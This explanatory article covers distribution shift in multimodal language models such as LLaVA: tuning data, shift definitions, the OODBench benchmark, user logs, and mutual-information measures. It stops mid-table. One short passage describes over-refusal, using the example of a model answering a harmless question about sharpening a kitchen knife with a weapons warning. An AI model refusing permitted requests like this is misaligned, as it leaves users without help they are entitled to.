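# Distribution shift between instruction tuning and deployment in multimodal large language models

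## How a vision-language model is tuned, and what a distribution shift is

A multimodal large language model, also called a vision-language model, takes an image and a text, usually a question or a request, and answers in text. Engineers build one by joining an image-recognition network to a large language model, then training the combination on example conversations about images. In this last stage, called instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate the example answers.

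The tuning examples come from certain photo collections, phrase questions in certain ways, and are mostly in one language. After release, people send the model other things, such as a receipt, an X-ray or a question in Korean. A distribution shift is the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is given later. It matters because the model stays fluent even as its accuracy drops, so a wrong answer about an unfamiliar image can read exactly like a correct one.

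### Three parts and two stages

*From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook by Vo (2026), describes the modern vision-language model as an image encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects them. A clear example is LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), an open model built from existing parts and introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its encoder is CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web, and its language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot. The projector connects the two, and in LLaVA it is a single matrix W. CLIP turns the image into a grid of vectors, and W converts each of them into a vector of the same length as Vicuna's word vectors. The language model then processes the image and text as one sequence.

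Training has two stages. In the first, only W changes. Liu and colleagues took 595,000 captioned images from a web collection, put a request for a brief description in front of each image and used the caption as the answer. In the second stage, training updates both W and the language model on the example conversations. The encoder stays fixed in both stages, so instruction tuning cannot recover image details that CLIP fails to record. In one test, the team skipped the first stage and trained directly on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and accuracy fell from 90.92% to 85.81%.

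The successor, LLaVA-1.5, keeps this design but replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and accepts larger images. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-stage recipe as standard, though one of the models it tests, Prism, combines the two stages into one.

### One conversation, from photograph to loss

One of LLaVA's examples uses a photograph of people packing luggage into a black car in an underground garage. The question is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and the answer begins "The image features a black sport utility vehicle".

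CLIP cuts the photograph, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, into squares 14 pixels wide. That makes a 16-by-16 grid, so 256 squares and 256 vectors. W converts them, and the language model receives them next to the words of the question. It then has to assign a probability to each token of the example answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), given the image, the question and the answer tokens that came before. The loss for the whole answer is

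loss = − Σ log p(answer token | image, question, earlier answer tokens)

In an invented example that treats each word as one token, suppose the model gives "black" a probability of 0.25 at its place in the sentence, "sport" 0.6, "utility" 0.95 and "vehicle" 0.9. The negative natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.51, 0.05 and 0.11, so these four words add 2.06 to the loss. Training then adjusts the weights to make the whole answer more probable, and the probability of "black" has the most room to rise. The words of the question add nothing to the loss, so the model learns only to produce answers given the questions.

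This objective is an average over the tuning data, so it barely constrains what the model does with inputs missing from that data. It also rewards the right word regardless of how the model arrived at it. If nearly every large car in the examples were black, the model could lower its loss on "black" by using the car's size and ignoring its colour. Such a regularity, which predicts the answer in the training data but does not make the answer right, is called a spurious correlation.

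### Where the examples came from

LLaVA's tuning set holds 158,000 examples on about 80,000 images, and the model that wrote the answers never had access to the images. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains that no strong model that could read images was publicly available in early 2023 to act as a teacher. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a text-only GPT-4 several human captions for each image and a list of objects with their bounding-box coordinates, and asked it to write in the tone of an assistant looking at the image. GPT-4 produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that require reasoning. For the conversations, the team kept only questions with a definite answer.

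This method needs photographs that already have captions and bounding boxes. MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with people, pets, vehicles, kitchens and streets, had both, and later teams kept using it. *To See is to Believe* (2023) replaced the text-only model that wrote the answers with GPT-4V, which accepts images, but it drew 110,000 pictures from LVIS, a collection whose images all come from COCO.

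LLaVA's developers traced two weaknesses to its tuning data. The model tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, because the data included few of them, and it did badly on academic tests that require a one-word reply. InstructBLIP, a rival tuned largely on short answers, had the opposite problem. It answered only "yes" when asked to explain in detail whether a scene was unusual. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper on LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) mixed long-answer and short-answer data and added a line to the short-answer questions specifying the answer format. Adding one short-answer dataset, VQAv2, with that line raised LLaVA's score on the yes/no benchmark MME from 809.6 to 1,323.8. The full mix has about 665,000 examples.

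| Part of the LLaVA-1.5 mix | Examples | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's own data | 158,000 | Free text |
| ShareGPT (chats with ChatGPT, no images) | 40,000 | Free text |
| VQAv2, GQA, OKVQA, OCR-VQA | 244,000 | A word or a phrase |
| A-OKVQA | 66,000 | The letter of the right option |
| TextCaps | 22,000 | A one-sentence caption |
| RefCOCO, Visual Genome | 134,000 | A description of a region, or its coordinates |

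Open conversation makes up only about a quarter of the examples that have an image. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) gives the same estimate. Every question about an image is in English. *VIGC* (2023) names COCO as the foundation of the LLaVA, OKVQA and A-OKVQA data, which total 233,000 examples. VQAv2 and RefCOCO also use COCO photographs and bring the total to 364,000, or 58% of the examples that have an image. The A-OKVQA figure is somewhat inflated because the team repeated each of its questions once per answer option. For LLaVA-1.5, the total still supports the claim by Oh and colleagues in the bottleneck paper that COCO supplies most of the tuning data.

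Later models are tuned on broader data. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) records that LLaVA-NeXT, the next model in the line, added documents, charts, diagrams and requests from real users. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a fully open project, tunes on 22 million examples, about 33 times as many as the LLaVA-1.5 mix. It lists the categories as captions, charts and tables, code and mathematics, specialised domains, general questions, locating and counting objects, reading text in images, and science. Bar charts were unfamiliar to LLaVA but are ordinary material for a model tuned on this set. The older mixes still matter because they are public and small enough to study. Much of the research on shift uses models tuned on them, so its results mainly describe those models.

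### Shift as a difference between two distributions

P is the distribution of the tuning data, where each example is an image, a question and an answer, and Q is the distribution of the data the model receives at test time or in use. A shift is any difference between P and Q. Data that resemble the tuning set are in-distribution, and data that do not are out-of-distribution. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts shifts by which input changes. In a visual shift, the images change while the questions stay much the same. In a text shift, the questions change in wording, language or kind, while the images stay the same. In a joint shift, both change, and how images and questions are paired may change too.

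Statisticians also classify shifts by what happens to the right answer. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the rule from input to answer still holds. For example, the answer to "What colour is the bus?" is "red" whether the photograph shows a red bus on a clear day or in fog. Semantic shift introduces content that the tuning data do not cover at all. For a model tuned on holiday photographs, an X-ray of a wrist with the question "Which bone is broken?" requires concepts that are absent from those photographs. The border between the two is not sharp for a model that answers in free text, and a child's drawing of a bus could count as either.

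Under conditional shift, the dependence itself changes. The same image and question may now have a different right answer. For a photograph of a car on the left side of a road, the right answer to "Is this car on the correct side?" is no in training examples from Texas but yes for a user in Leeds. The pairing of image and question can also change while each stays familiar. A photograph of an empty sofa and the question "What colour is the dog?" are both ordinary, but LLaVA's conversation data would hardly ever have put them together, because the team kept only questions with definite answers.

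To say how large a shift is, researchers need a distance between distributions. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M), where D_KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and ln 2, about 0.693, when they do not overlap. Suppose there are only three kinds of images.

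| | Photographs | Documents | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (tuning) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Q (use) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| M (average) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For P, the sum is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25), which is 0.376 − 0.045 = 0.331. The X-rays add nothing because P gives them no weight. For Q, it is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25), which is −0.183 + 0.055 + 0.347 = 0.218 after rounding. Adding half of each sum gives a divergence of about 0.275, some 40% of the maximum. P and Q are each compared with M because a direct comparison of Q with P would divide by P's zero for X-rays and come out infinite.

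The divergence does not measure how similar the categories are, so it would stay at 0.275 if cartoons replaced the X-rays, although cartoons are surely closer to photographs. Real images do not come in three bins, so Oh, Fang and their co-authors estimate the divergence from the vectors that pre-trained encoders assign to images and texts, and the result then depends partly on the encoder. A divergence between inputs also does not measure differences in the answers. In the example of the car on the left, the photographs and questions could be identical in Texas and Leeds, so the input divergence would be zero even though the model would still be wrong.

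### Scoring free-text answers

Measuring the damage is a separate problem, since two good descriptions of a garage may share few words. The usual solution is to have another language model act as judge. The win rate is the share of questions on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer:

win rate = average of [1 if r(question, model's answer) > r(question, reference answer), otherwise 0]

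Here r is the judge's score. Oh, Fang and colleagues use GPT-4 both as the judge and to generate the reference answers. The judge receives only text, with a correct caption replacing the image. They also propose a cheaper measure based on mutual information, which is roughly how much one can learn about an answer from its question.

The original LLaVA paper reports a relative score rather than a win rate. The judge grades the model's answer and the reference answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the model's total as a percentage of the reference's. A model that earned 8 against the reference's 9 on every question would have a relative score of 89% and a win rate of zero. A relative score can exceed 100%.

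When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same LLaVA answers three times, the overall score varied with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Consistent grades can still be wrong, though. GPT-4 also wrote LLaVA's tuning answers and the reference answers, so some of the score may come from sounding like GPT-4.

With that caution, relative scores give a first indication of how the make-up of the tuning data matters. On the same 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs, LLaVA scored 85.1% with its full tuning data, 21.5% without instruction tuning, and 73.8% when tuned on conversations alone. In the conversation-only version, the score on detailed description, which it had not been tuned to do, fell from 75.3% to 59.8%. Part of that fall may reflect the smaller number of examples, since the score on conversation questions also fell by 6.6 points. But quantity does not seem to be the main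 cause. LLaVA-1.5, which started with a larger mix, kept more than 98% of its performance when half of the mix was removed at random, which left fewer examples of every kind but did not remove any kind entirely.

### Difficulty, attack and hallucination

On a second test, 60 questions about 24 images that include memes, paintings and sketches, LLaVA's relative score was 67.3%, almost 18 points below its score on COCO photographs. This gap does not measure the effect of distribution shift alone, because Liu and colleagues also designed the test to be challenging. One question asks for the brand of a yogurt in a crowded fridge, which would be hard in any photograph. A question can be difficult without being out-of-distribution, like counting thirty overlapping suitcases in a COCO picture, and naming the animal in a woodcut of a cat is easy despite the shift. Isolating the effect of the shift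 requires holding difficulty fixed while changing the data, or at least comparing with a model whose tuning data covered the new material.

In an adversarial attack, the attacker searches for an input that makes a particular model fail, and often finds one that differs from an ordinary photograph by only a few invisible pixel changes. Formally, this changes Q too, as a natural shift does. But in a natural shift nobody chose the inputs to exploit the model's weaknesses, so the average loss over Q is the sensible measure. For attacks, the worst-case loss matters, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

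Hallucination is a fault in the answer, where the text reports something that is not in the image. A shift may cause it, but it also happens on data similar to the training data. The POPE benchmark asks whether a named object is present in a COCO photograph. Even when the benchmark picked the absent objects at random, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored only 76.3 out of 100, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.3. The score, F1, penalises both missed objects and false reports. The LLaVA-1.5 paper offers an explanation that does not involve shift. If the example descriptions mention details too fine for the encoder to resolve, the model learns to write such details without visual evidence. Hallucination fell markedly when the team raised the image resolution.

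### The failures at stake

The simplest failure is a wrong answer. LLaVA answered "yes" when asked whether the same fridge held strawberry yogurt, though the yogurt and strawberries in it were separate items. An invented detail can do more harm because the rest of the description is correct. Liu and colleagues showed the models a beach at sunset with a city skyline behind it, asked what was happening in the desert, and told them to point out any factual error in the question. LLaVA described the beach and then added that the scene was set in a desert, while LLaVA-1.5 replied that there was no desert.

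A model should abstain when an image does not contain the information needed to answer a question. This is the case for some of the photographs in VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from visually impaired people. LLaVA-1.5 abstained on 11.1% of the unanswerable questions by default, and on 67.8% when the prompt told it to reply "Unanswerable" if the information was insufficient. The model therefore had much of the ability to abstain but did not use it without the instruction. Even with the instruction, it gave answers that the photograph could not support to about a third of these questions, and the person asking may have no way to check them.

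The opposite fault is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request. For example, a user might photograph a kitchen knife, ask how to sharpen it and get a warning about weapons. An instruction that reduces missing abstention can increase over-refusal by making the model too willing to decline. The 67.8% figure covers only questions that had no answer, so it doesn't measure how often the same instruction led LLaVA-1.5 to withhold an answer that was in the photograph.

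## Which data count as outside the training distribution

Calling an image out-of-distribution requires knowing the training distribution, and for many widely used vision-language models only the developer knows it. OpenAI and Google have not published the training data for GPT-4o or Gemini. Open models pose a different problem because they learn in stages. Before LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning, its image encoder, CLIP, had already learned from captioned images across the web. If chest X-rays appear in that web collection but not in the tuning data, they are out-of-distribution relative to tuning but in-distribution relative to pre-training.

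Researchers have used three definitions of out-of-distribution data. Some measure distance from known tuning data, some treat accuracy close to guessing as a sign of shift, and some use separate image-text models to identify unfamiliar data. The same image often counts as out-of-distribution under one definition but not another.

### Distance from known tuning data

Oh and colleagues take the tuning data as the reference. They represent it with LLaVA-Bench COCO, a 90-question test on COCO photographs, which they call in-distribution because it resembles what the LLaVA models learned from. They grade other data by its distance from this set. For natural shifts, they use an encoder to turn the examples in both sets into vectors, compute the average distance between the new vectors and those from LLaVA-Bench COCO, and split the new data into grades by that distance. For synthetic shifts, the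 grade is how strongly they changed the input. Across 27 graded variants, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT tended to do worse the further the data lay from LLaVA-Bench COCO.

The distance does not depend on the models' answers, so the models could have done equally well at every distance, which would have shown the hypothesis to be wrong.

COCO is a weak stand-in for LLaVA-1.5's tuning data because its photographs make up only 58% of the examples that have an image. The rest include OCR-VQA, a set of questions about book covers. The model was tuned on many thousands of book covers, yet they are far from COCO street scenes. The mismatch is larger for LLaVA-NeXT, whose tuning data include documents and charts. Distance can rank images from nearer to further away, but it has no natural cut-off, so the researcher has to decide where "outside" begins. If a model's tuning data are secret, researchers cannot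 measure distance from them.

### Accuracy close to guessing

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, treat the pre-training data as the training distribution. Developers rarely disclose these data, so the team used accuracy as a proxy for coverage. They ran four models on eleven public datasets without any task-specific training, and where accuracy was close to random guessing, they inferred that pre-training had covered such data poorly.

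Four medical datasets stood out: Camelyon17 (detecting tumours in tissue images), HAM10000 (classifying seven skin diseases), NIH-Chest (classifying lung images with fifteen labels) and a COVID set with three types of pneumonia image. Gemini scored 54.55% on 77 Camelyon17 images from one hospital, where guessing gives 50%. With so few images, a gap of that size occurs by chance quite often.

Accuracy near chance can have causes other than unfamiliar data. The sign of disease may be too fine for the encoder's resolution, or the labels may be unreliable. The model could also have been trained on a million chest X-rays whose captions never named the disease, so that only the diagnosis is new. Nor does good accuracy prove that the data are familiar, since a model may recognize a cat in a woodcut even if its training data included no woodcuts.

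Distribution shift can't explain a model's poor performance if that performance is the only evidence of the shift. For example, Gemini's accuracy on Camelyon17 is 54.55%. If this is the only reason to call the dataset out-of-distribution, then doing so just restates that Gemini does badly on it. No result could contradict the explanation, because any dataset on which the model did well would not be counted as out-of-distribution.

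Zhou and colleagues mostly avoid this circular reasoning. They use the proxy to find datasets for testing a remedy, which is to put worked examples in the prompt. But Oh and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that models struggle in specialised fields, and then argue that the fundamental cause of such failures is a shift away from the tuning data. That step is circular. It also replaces pre-training data with tuning data as the reference, although the proxy was meant to detect a gap from pre-training. Their graded experiments avoid the circularity because they measure the distance separately from the loss.

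Attributing a model's failure to distribution shift requires some evidence about its training data. If the instruction-tuning data are open, researchers could search them for stained tissue slides and, if they find none, predict that the model will fail on such slides before testing it.

### OODBench and its selection of objects

In *OODBench*, a benchmark released in February 2026, Lin, Bai and colleagues look for out-of-distribution data in ordinary photographs. They classify pairs of an image and an object category, so one photograph can be in-distribution for "dog" and out-of-distribution for "bottle". A pair counts as out-of-distribution if the object is present but has little to do with the main content of the scene, or if it appears in an unusual form. They reason that captions and training conversations mostly describe the main objects in their usual shapes, so a model learns the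 link between word and image poorly for everything else.

To find such pairs, the team uses contrastive models, which learn by matching. Given an image and several candidate captions, the model has to give the highest score to the caption that belongs to the image. Lin and colleagues derive what the score f of an ideally trained model would be for an image x and a caption c:

f(x, c) = τ · PMI(x, c) + b(x), where PMI(x, c) = log [ p(c | x) / p(c) ]

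Here τ is a fixed scale and b(x) depends only on the image. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when the caption is much more likely given the image than without it. If "bottle" fits 2% of all images but 20% of images like this one, the PMI is ln 10, or about 2.3. If it fits only 1% of images like this one, the PMI is ln 0.5, or about −0.7. A low score for an object that is present therefore means that the image gives the contrastive model only weak evidence for it.

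The selection runs as follows.

1. The team takes labelled images from the validation sets of four public collections: COCO and LVIS for everyday scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes for driving. It rewrites awkward labels, so that "human.pedestrian.adult" becomes "Adult Pedestrian", and drops vague ones such as "debris".
2. Two contrastive models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score each labelled object against its image.
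3. A model flags the pair if the score is below a threshold of 0.05, or if some other category scores higher for the same image.
4. Pairs that only one of the two models flags form the simple set, and pairs that both flag form the hard set.
5. People inspect samples of the result to check that they fit the definition.

Taken as written, the rule about other categories flags every object in a photograph except the one with the top score. This fits the aim of finding secondary objects, but it flags many of them. A street scene with a bus, a cyclist and a dog would yield at least two for each model. Applying one threshold to all images is also a problem unless the scores are first normalised image by image. The term b(x) cancels out when a model ranks categories within one image, but not when scores from different images are compared with the same threshold.

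Each pair becomes two questions, "Does this image contain a [class]?" and the same question with "not contain", so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. Random downsampling reduced the first version from about 77,000 questions to about 40,000, with 22,000 in the simple set and 18,000 in the hard set. The comparison set consists of random pairs that the filter had not flagged. Lin and colleagues call these pairs in-distribution, but "unflagged" is safer because the label is based on the outputs of CLIP and BLIP-2.

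### What ten models lost

| Model | Unflagged (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) | Loss, unflagged to hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 26.8 |
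| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 | 28.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 | 31.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 33.2 |

The average loss is 26.5 points, and the two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini, are in the middle of the range. Lin and colleagues say that every model declines steadily from unflagged to simple to hard, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set than on the simple one.

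Many of the errors are missed objects. Recall, the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" that the model gets right, fell from 84.3% to 41.5% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 95.7% to 71.0% for GPT-4o. In a driving scene, this error means the model fails to report an object such as a pedestrian or a traffic cone.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Gemini rose from 63.5% to 73.5% on the hard set, and InternVL2 gained about as much. GPT-4o got worse, and its accuracy on the unflagged questions dropped from 92.0% to 78.1%. LLaVA-NeXT lost almost 20 points on those questions.

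The team also tested harder tasks on images with at least two labelled categories. The model had to confirm that an object was present, then count it, then say whether one category outnumbered another. GPT-4o scored 94.8%, 48.3% and 30.8% on the three tasks for unflagged objects, and 76.4%, 36.0% and 24.4% for the hard set. Recognition fell the most, by 18.4 percentage points. Counting was already poor on unflagged objects, which reflects the difficulty of the task more than the shift.

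### Unfamiliar, or only hard to see?

A contrastive score can be low for reasons unrelated to training. A wine glass that is ten pixels tall and half hidden behind a vase will probably score low, and many people would miss it too. If the filter mostly collects such objects, the benchmark measures how well a model recognizes objects that are hard to see.

Lin and colleagues answer this with a comparison. They treat blurred, occluded and low-resolution images as hard but in-distribution, lying at the thin edges of the training data. To collect hard objects from COCO, they ran YOLOv8, a standard object detector, and scored each object it proposed by

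hardness = (1 − p)² · (−log p)

where p is the detector's probability for its best category. A confident detection with p = 0.9 scores about 0.001, and a doubtful one with p = 0.3 scores about 0.59. They kept the hardest objects in each category and tested nine models on them and on the hard OODBench questions from COCO.

The two sets were hard for different models. Gemini lost 6.0 points on the detector's hard objects and 25.1 on OODBench, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 33.2 and 15.5. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two losses was −0.65 (p = 0.059). In 1,000 fresh samples of the detector's hard objects, the losses always correlated above 0.9 with those on the original hard set, so sampling noise does not explain the difference. The variance in losses across models was 4.6 times as large on the detector's objects as on OODBench (p = 0.023). Only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO items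 in OODBench (4.1%, although the paper prints 0.0406%) were also among the detector's hard objects.

This is good evidence that OODBench differs from what one detector finds difficult, but weaker evidence that the material is unfamiliar. A detector and a contrastive model have different weaknesses, so each could pick out its own kind of hard object from familiar scenes. The average loss was also nearly the same, at 18.8 points for OODBench and 19.2 for the detector's objects. Lin and colleagues read the evenness of the losses on OODBench as a mark of true shift, but one could argue the reverse. The nine models learned from different data, so material outside one model's distribution may be inside another's, and a real shift should affect them unevenly. One would expect even losses from objects that are simply hard to make out. Testing people on the same questions would help, because if people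 spot an object at once and models miss it, the difficulty is not just that the object is hard to see.

The team also checked the training data directly. It found 50 open models whose listed training data includes COCO, and applied the same filter to COCO's training images. It then searched each model's training text about each flagged image, including captions and conversations, for any mention of the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, the upper confidence bound on the share of flagged pairs with a mention was at most 5%. For 27, it was at most 2%. The flagged training and validation images were practically indistinguishable in a statistical comparison, so the result should carry over to the benchmark.

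This answers part of the objection, since the training text for these images hardly ever names the flagged objects. But a model whose training text doesn't mention the bottle in one photograph may have learned about bottles from thousands of others. It would also help to know how often the same texts mention unflagged objects. The 50 models are not independent, since 13 are different sizes of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5. Only two of the ten models in the accuracy table, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, are among the 50.

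Lin and colleagues conclude that the flagged pairs are also out-of-distribution for GPT-4o and Gemini, because both did significantly worse on them, by amounts similar to those of the two InternVL models. This reasoning is circular in the same way as the near-chance proxy, since it treats poor performance as evidence that data are out-of-distribution. The same problem affects the filter's settings. The team tried one to four contrastive models and chose two because the tested models scored lowest on the resulting data, which it took as the closest match to their out-of-distribution material. It chose the threshold of 0.05 partly because this gave the widest gap between the simple and hard sets for Llama-3.2-Vision. The choice of scorer matters little, since replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with other contrastive models changed accuracy by no more than about two points. OODBench is a useful test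 of whether a model notices objects that are not the subject of the picture, but it is a much less certain measure of distance from the training data.

### Three awkward cases

Each definition has images that it handles badly. Here "out" means out-of-distribution.

| Image | Distance from tuning data | Accuracy near guessing | OODBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chest X-ray, present in pre-training but not in tuning | Out | Out if the model cannot name the disease | Depends on whether CLIP and BLIP-2 connect the image with the word |
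| An umbrella blown inside out on a city street | Probably in, as the rest of the scene is ordinary | In if the model still says "umbrella" | Out, because of the odd shape |
| A photograph too blurred for anyone to read | Out if the blur moves its vector far enough | Out | In by definition, though its low scores could get it flagged |

The remedy for the X-ray depends on whether it falls outside the pre-training data or only outside the instruction-tuning data. If pre-training linked such images to diagnoses, a modest number of tuning examples may be enough to get the model to use that knowledge. If it did not, tuning also has to teach the medical knowledge, using only the visual features that LLaVA's frozen encoder provides. An evaluator who knows only that the image is missing from the tuning data cannot tell which case applies.

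Measurements of whole images can miss a single unusual object. A street scene with one inverted umbrella is close to other street scenes, so the umbrella barely changes the average distance. OODBench has an advantage here because it looks at pairs of image and object.

A model can fail on inputs that resemble its tuning data, so failure alone does not prove distribution shift. If a photograph is too blurred to show what a street sign says, further training cannot recover the text. A model that guesses at the sign makes a mistake whether or not its tuning data included blurred images.

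No definition of "out-of-distribution" works for every purpose. For open models, distance from the tuning data is the most useful definition because researchers can check it without looking at the model's errors. This is a reason to keep it as the default. Claims about which data are out-of-distribution for closed models need more caution because they usually rest on the models' errors alone.

### What people actually send

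The other half of the comparison is the data that users supply. Two large collections of logs come from public websites where people chat with vision-language models and vote on the answers. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) contains 230,000 conversations gathered between February and September 2024, and *WildVision* (2024) is an earlier collection. The table compares the ordinary chats in the two collections, using figures from the *VisionArena* paper.

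| | VisionArena-Chat | WildVision-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 | 45,170 |
| Models | 45 | 9 |
| Languages | 138 | 26 |
| Average number of turns | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Average prompt length (tokens) | 184 | 81 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 634 | 172 |

The image questions used to tune LLaVA-1.5 are all in English, so the languages alone amount to a text shift. But many of the 138 languages have too few examples to compare models reliably. The conversations average 1.5 turns, so roughly half or more end after a single exchange.

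The images also differ from COCO's kitchens and streets. Chou and colleagues grouped 50,000 of the English conversations by topic. People asked the model to help with mathematics and code, identify who painted a picture or where a photograph was taken, analyse tables and diagrams, explain jokes, and write stories. To the team's surprise, most questions required the model to read text in the image, and many images were homework problems. In *WildVision*, the most common requests were to recognise, describe or analyse something, and the most popular images came from entertainment, mainly games, films and television.

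When users compared two anonymous models, they rated both answers as bad for 31.1% of homework questions and 29.4% of coding questions, but for only 11.3% of requests for a plain description. The early tuning sets taught description most thoroughly, so distribution shift could explain this pattern. Task difficulty could explain it equally well, because there are more ways to get an algebra problem wrong than a caption.

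Chou and colleagues also tested tuning on data from real use. They tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 100,000 VisionArena conversations and another on 100,000 LLaVA examples. On MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images, the VisionArena version scored 43.0% and the LLaVA version 27.9%. On a benchmark built from WildVision conversations, they scored 56.9 and 10.4. A closer match to real questions probably explains part of the difference. But the VisionArena answers came from strong models that could see the images, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's. Because the datasets differ in both their questions and the quality of their answers, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

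These logs are a skewed sample. Chou and colleagues think most of their users live in North America, Europe and East Asia and work in technical fields. Some came for free access to paid models, and others probably came to try to make the models fail. About 15% of the VisionArena chats use an image from a "random image" button, which draws on fixed sets of cartoons, charts, documents, paintings and photographs containing text. The team also removed images with human faces before release, so pictures of people are rarer in the published data than in the original chats. The logs date from 2024, when models were less capable and people may have asked less of them.

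The size of the shift also depends on the model, and much of this material is ordinary for one tuned as broadly as LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Chou and colleagues say that VisionArena poorly covers medicine, geospatial work and visual assistance, such as telling blind users what is in front of them. A wrong answer in these fields can do real harm, and the VisionArena logs give little idea of what users in them would send.

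## How much a shift can cost in theory

The VisionArena logs contain few medical conversations, so a hospital cannot use them to estimate how much performance a vision-language model would lose on X-rays. Measuring the loss directly would require images, questions and answers from radiologists. A theory could reduce that work by using the size of the shift to calculate an upper limit on the loss.

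In the paper that sorts shifts into visual, text and joint, Oh and colleagues derived a limit on how far a model's score can fall between the tuning distribution P and a new distribution Q. They score a model by how closely its answers depend on its queries, each of which is an image paired with a question. They call their framework the first of its kind for multimodal large language models.

### Mutual information and its ceiling

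Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain an outcome is. It equals −Σ p ln p over the possible outcomes. An even yes/no split has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.693, and four equally likely options have ln 4, about 1.386. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about the answer Y that disappears once the query X is known:

I(X; Y) = average of ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

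Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the answer once the query is known. A model that calls every picture "a nice photo" has zero mutual information, because H(Y) is zero. So does a model that picks its answers at random, because knowing the query doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Mutual information is high only if the answers vary with the queries.

Instruction tuning raises a lower bound on the mutual information between queries and reference answers in the tuning data. This mutual information equals H(Y), minus the average training loss, plus the average divergence between the reference answers and the model's predictions. Because a divergence is never negative, the mutual information is at least H(Y) minus the loss, and this bound rises as training reduces the loss.

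Oh and colleagues explain why comparing the mutual information between queries and a tuned model's own answers on familiar and unfamiliar data is not a reliable way to compare performance. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the answers, H(Y), which may differ between the two datasets. For example, medical answers may draw on a narrower range of words than general ones, so a model with a value of 2.0 on general images and 1.0 on medical images is not necessarily half as good on the medical images.

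Raw mutual information can be higher for a model that makes errors than for a perfect one if their questions have different numbers of options. A perfect model on balanced yes/no questions reaches 0.693 nats, the maximum for two options. On balanced questions with four options, a model that is right 85% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options, reaches about 0.80 nats.

### Subtracting the reference

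To remove the ceiling, Oh and colleagues subtract the mutual information that the reference answers have with the same queries. They call the result effective mutual information (EMI), and the fall in EMI from P to Q the EMI difference (EMID):

EMI = I(query; model's answer) − I(query; reference answer)

EMID = EMI on P − EMI on Q

A larger EMID means a larger loss. The idea resembles excess risk in statistics, which is a model's error minus the lowest error achievable on the same data. In the example, the perfect yes/no model now has an EMI of 0 and the four-option model has −0.59, so they are in the right order.

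The subtraction aligns the top of the scale across domains but not the bottom. Pure guessing gives an EMI of −0.693 on yes/no questions and −1.386 on four-option questions, so an EMID of 0.5 is most of the possible loss on yes/no questions but only about a third of it on four-option questions. EMI can also rise above 0. If the references for a photograph vary among many acceptable descriptions, the answers of a model that always describes that photograph the same way depend more tightly on the query than the references do.

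Suppose half the right answers are "yes", the reference answers are always right, and the model is right on 95% of in-distribution questions and 70% of the others. Suppose also that every question within each group has the same chance of a wrong answer, and that the errors are split evenly between "yes" and "no". If the model's accuracy is a, the uncertainty left in its answer is h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

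| | In-distribution (95%) | Out-of-distribution (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information of the reference answers | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Uncertainty left in the model's answer, h(a) | 0.199 | 0.611 |
| Mutual information of the model's answers | 0.495 | 0.082 |
| EMI | −0.199 | −0.611 |

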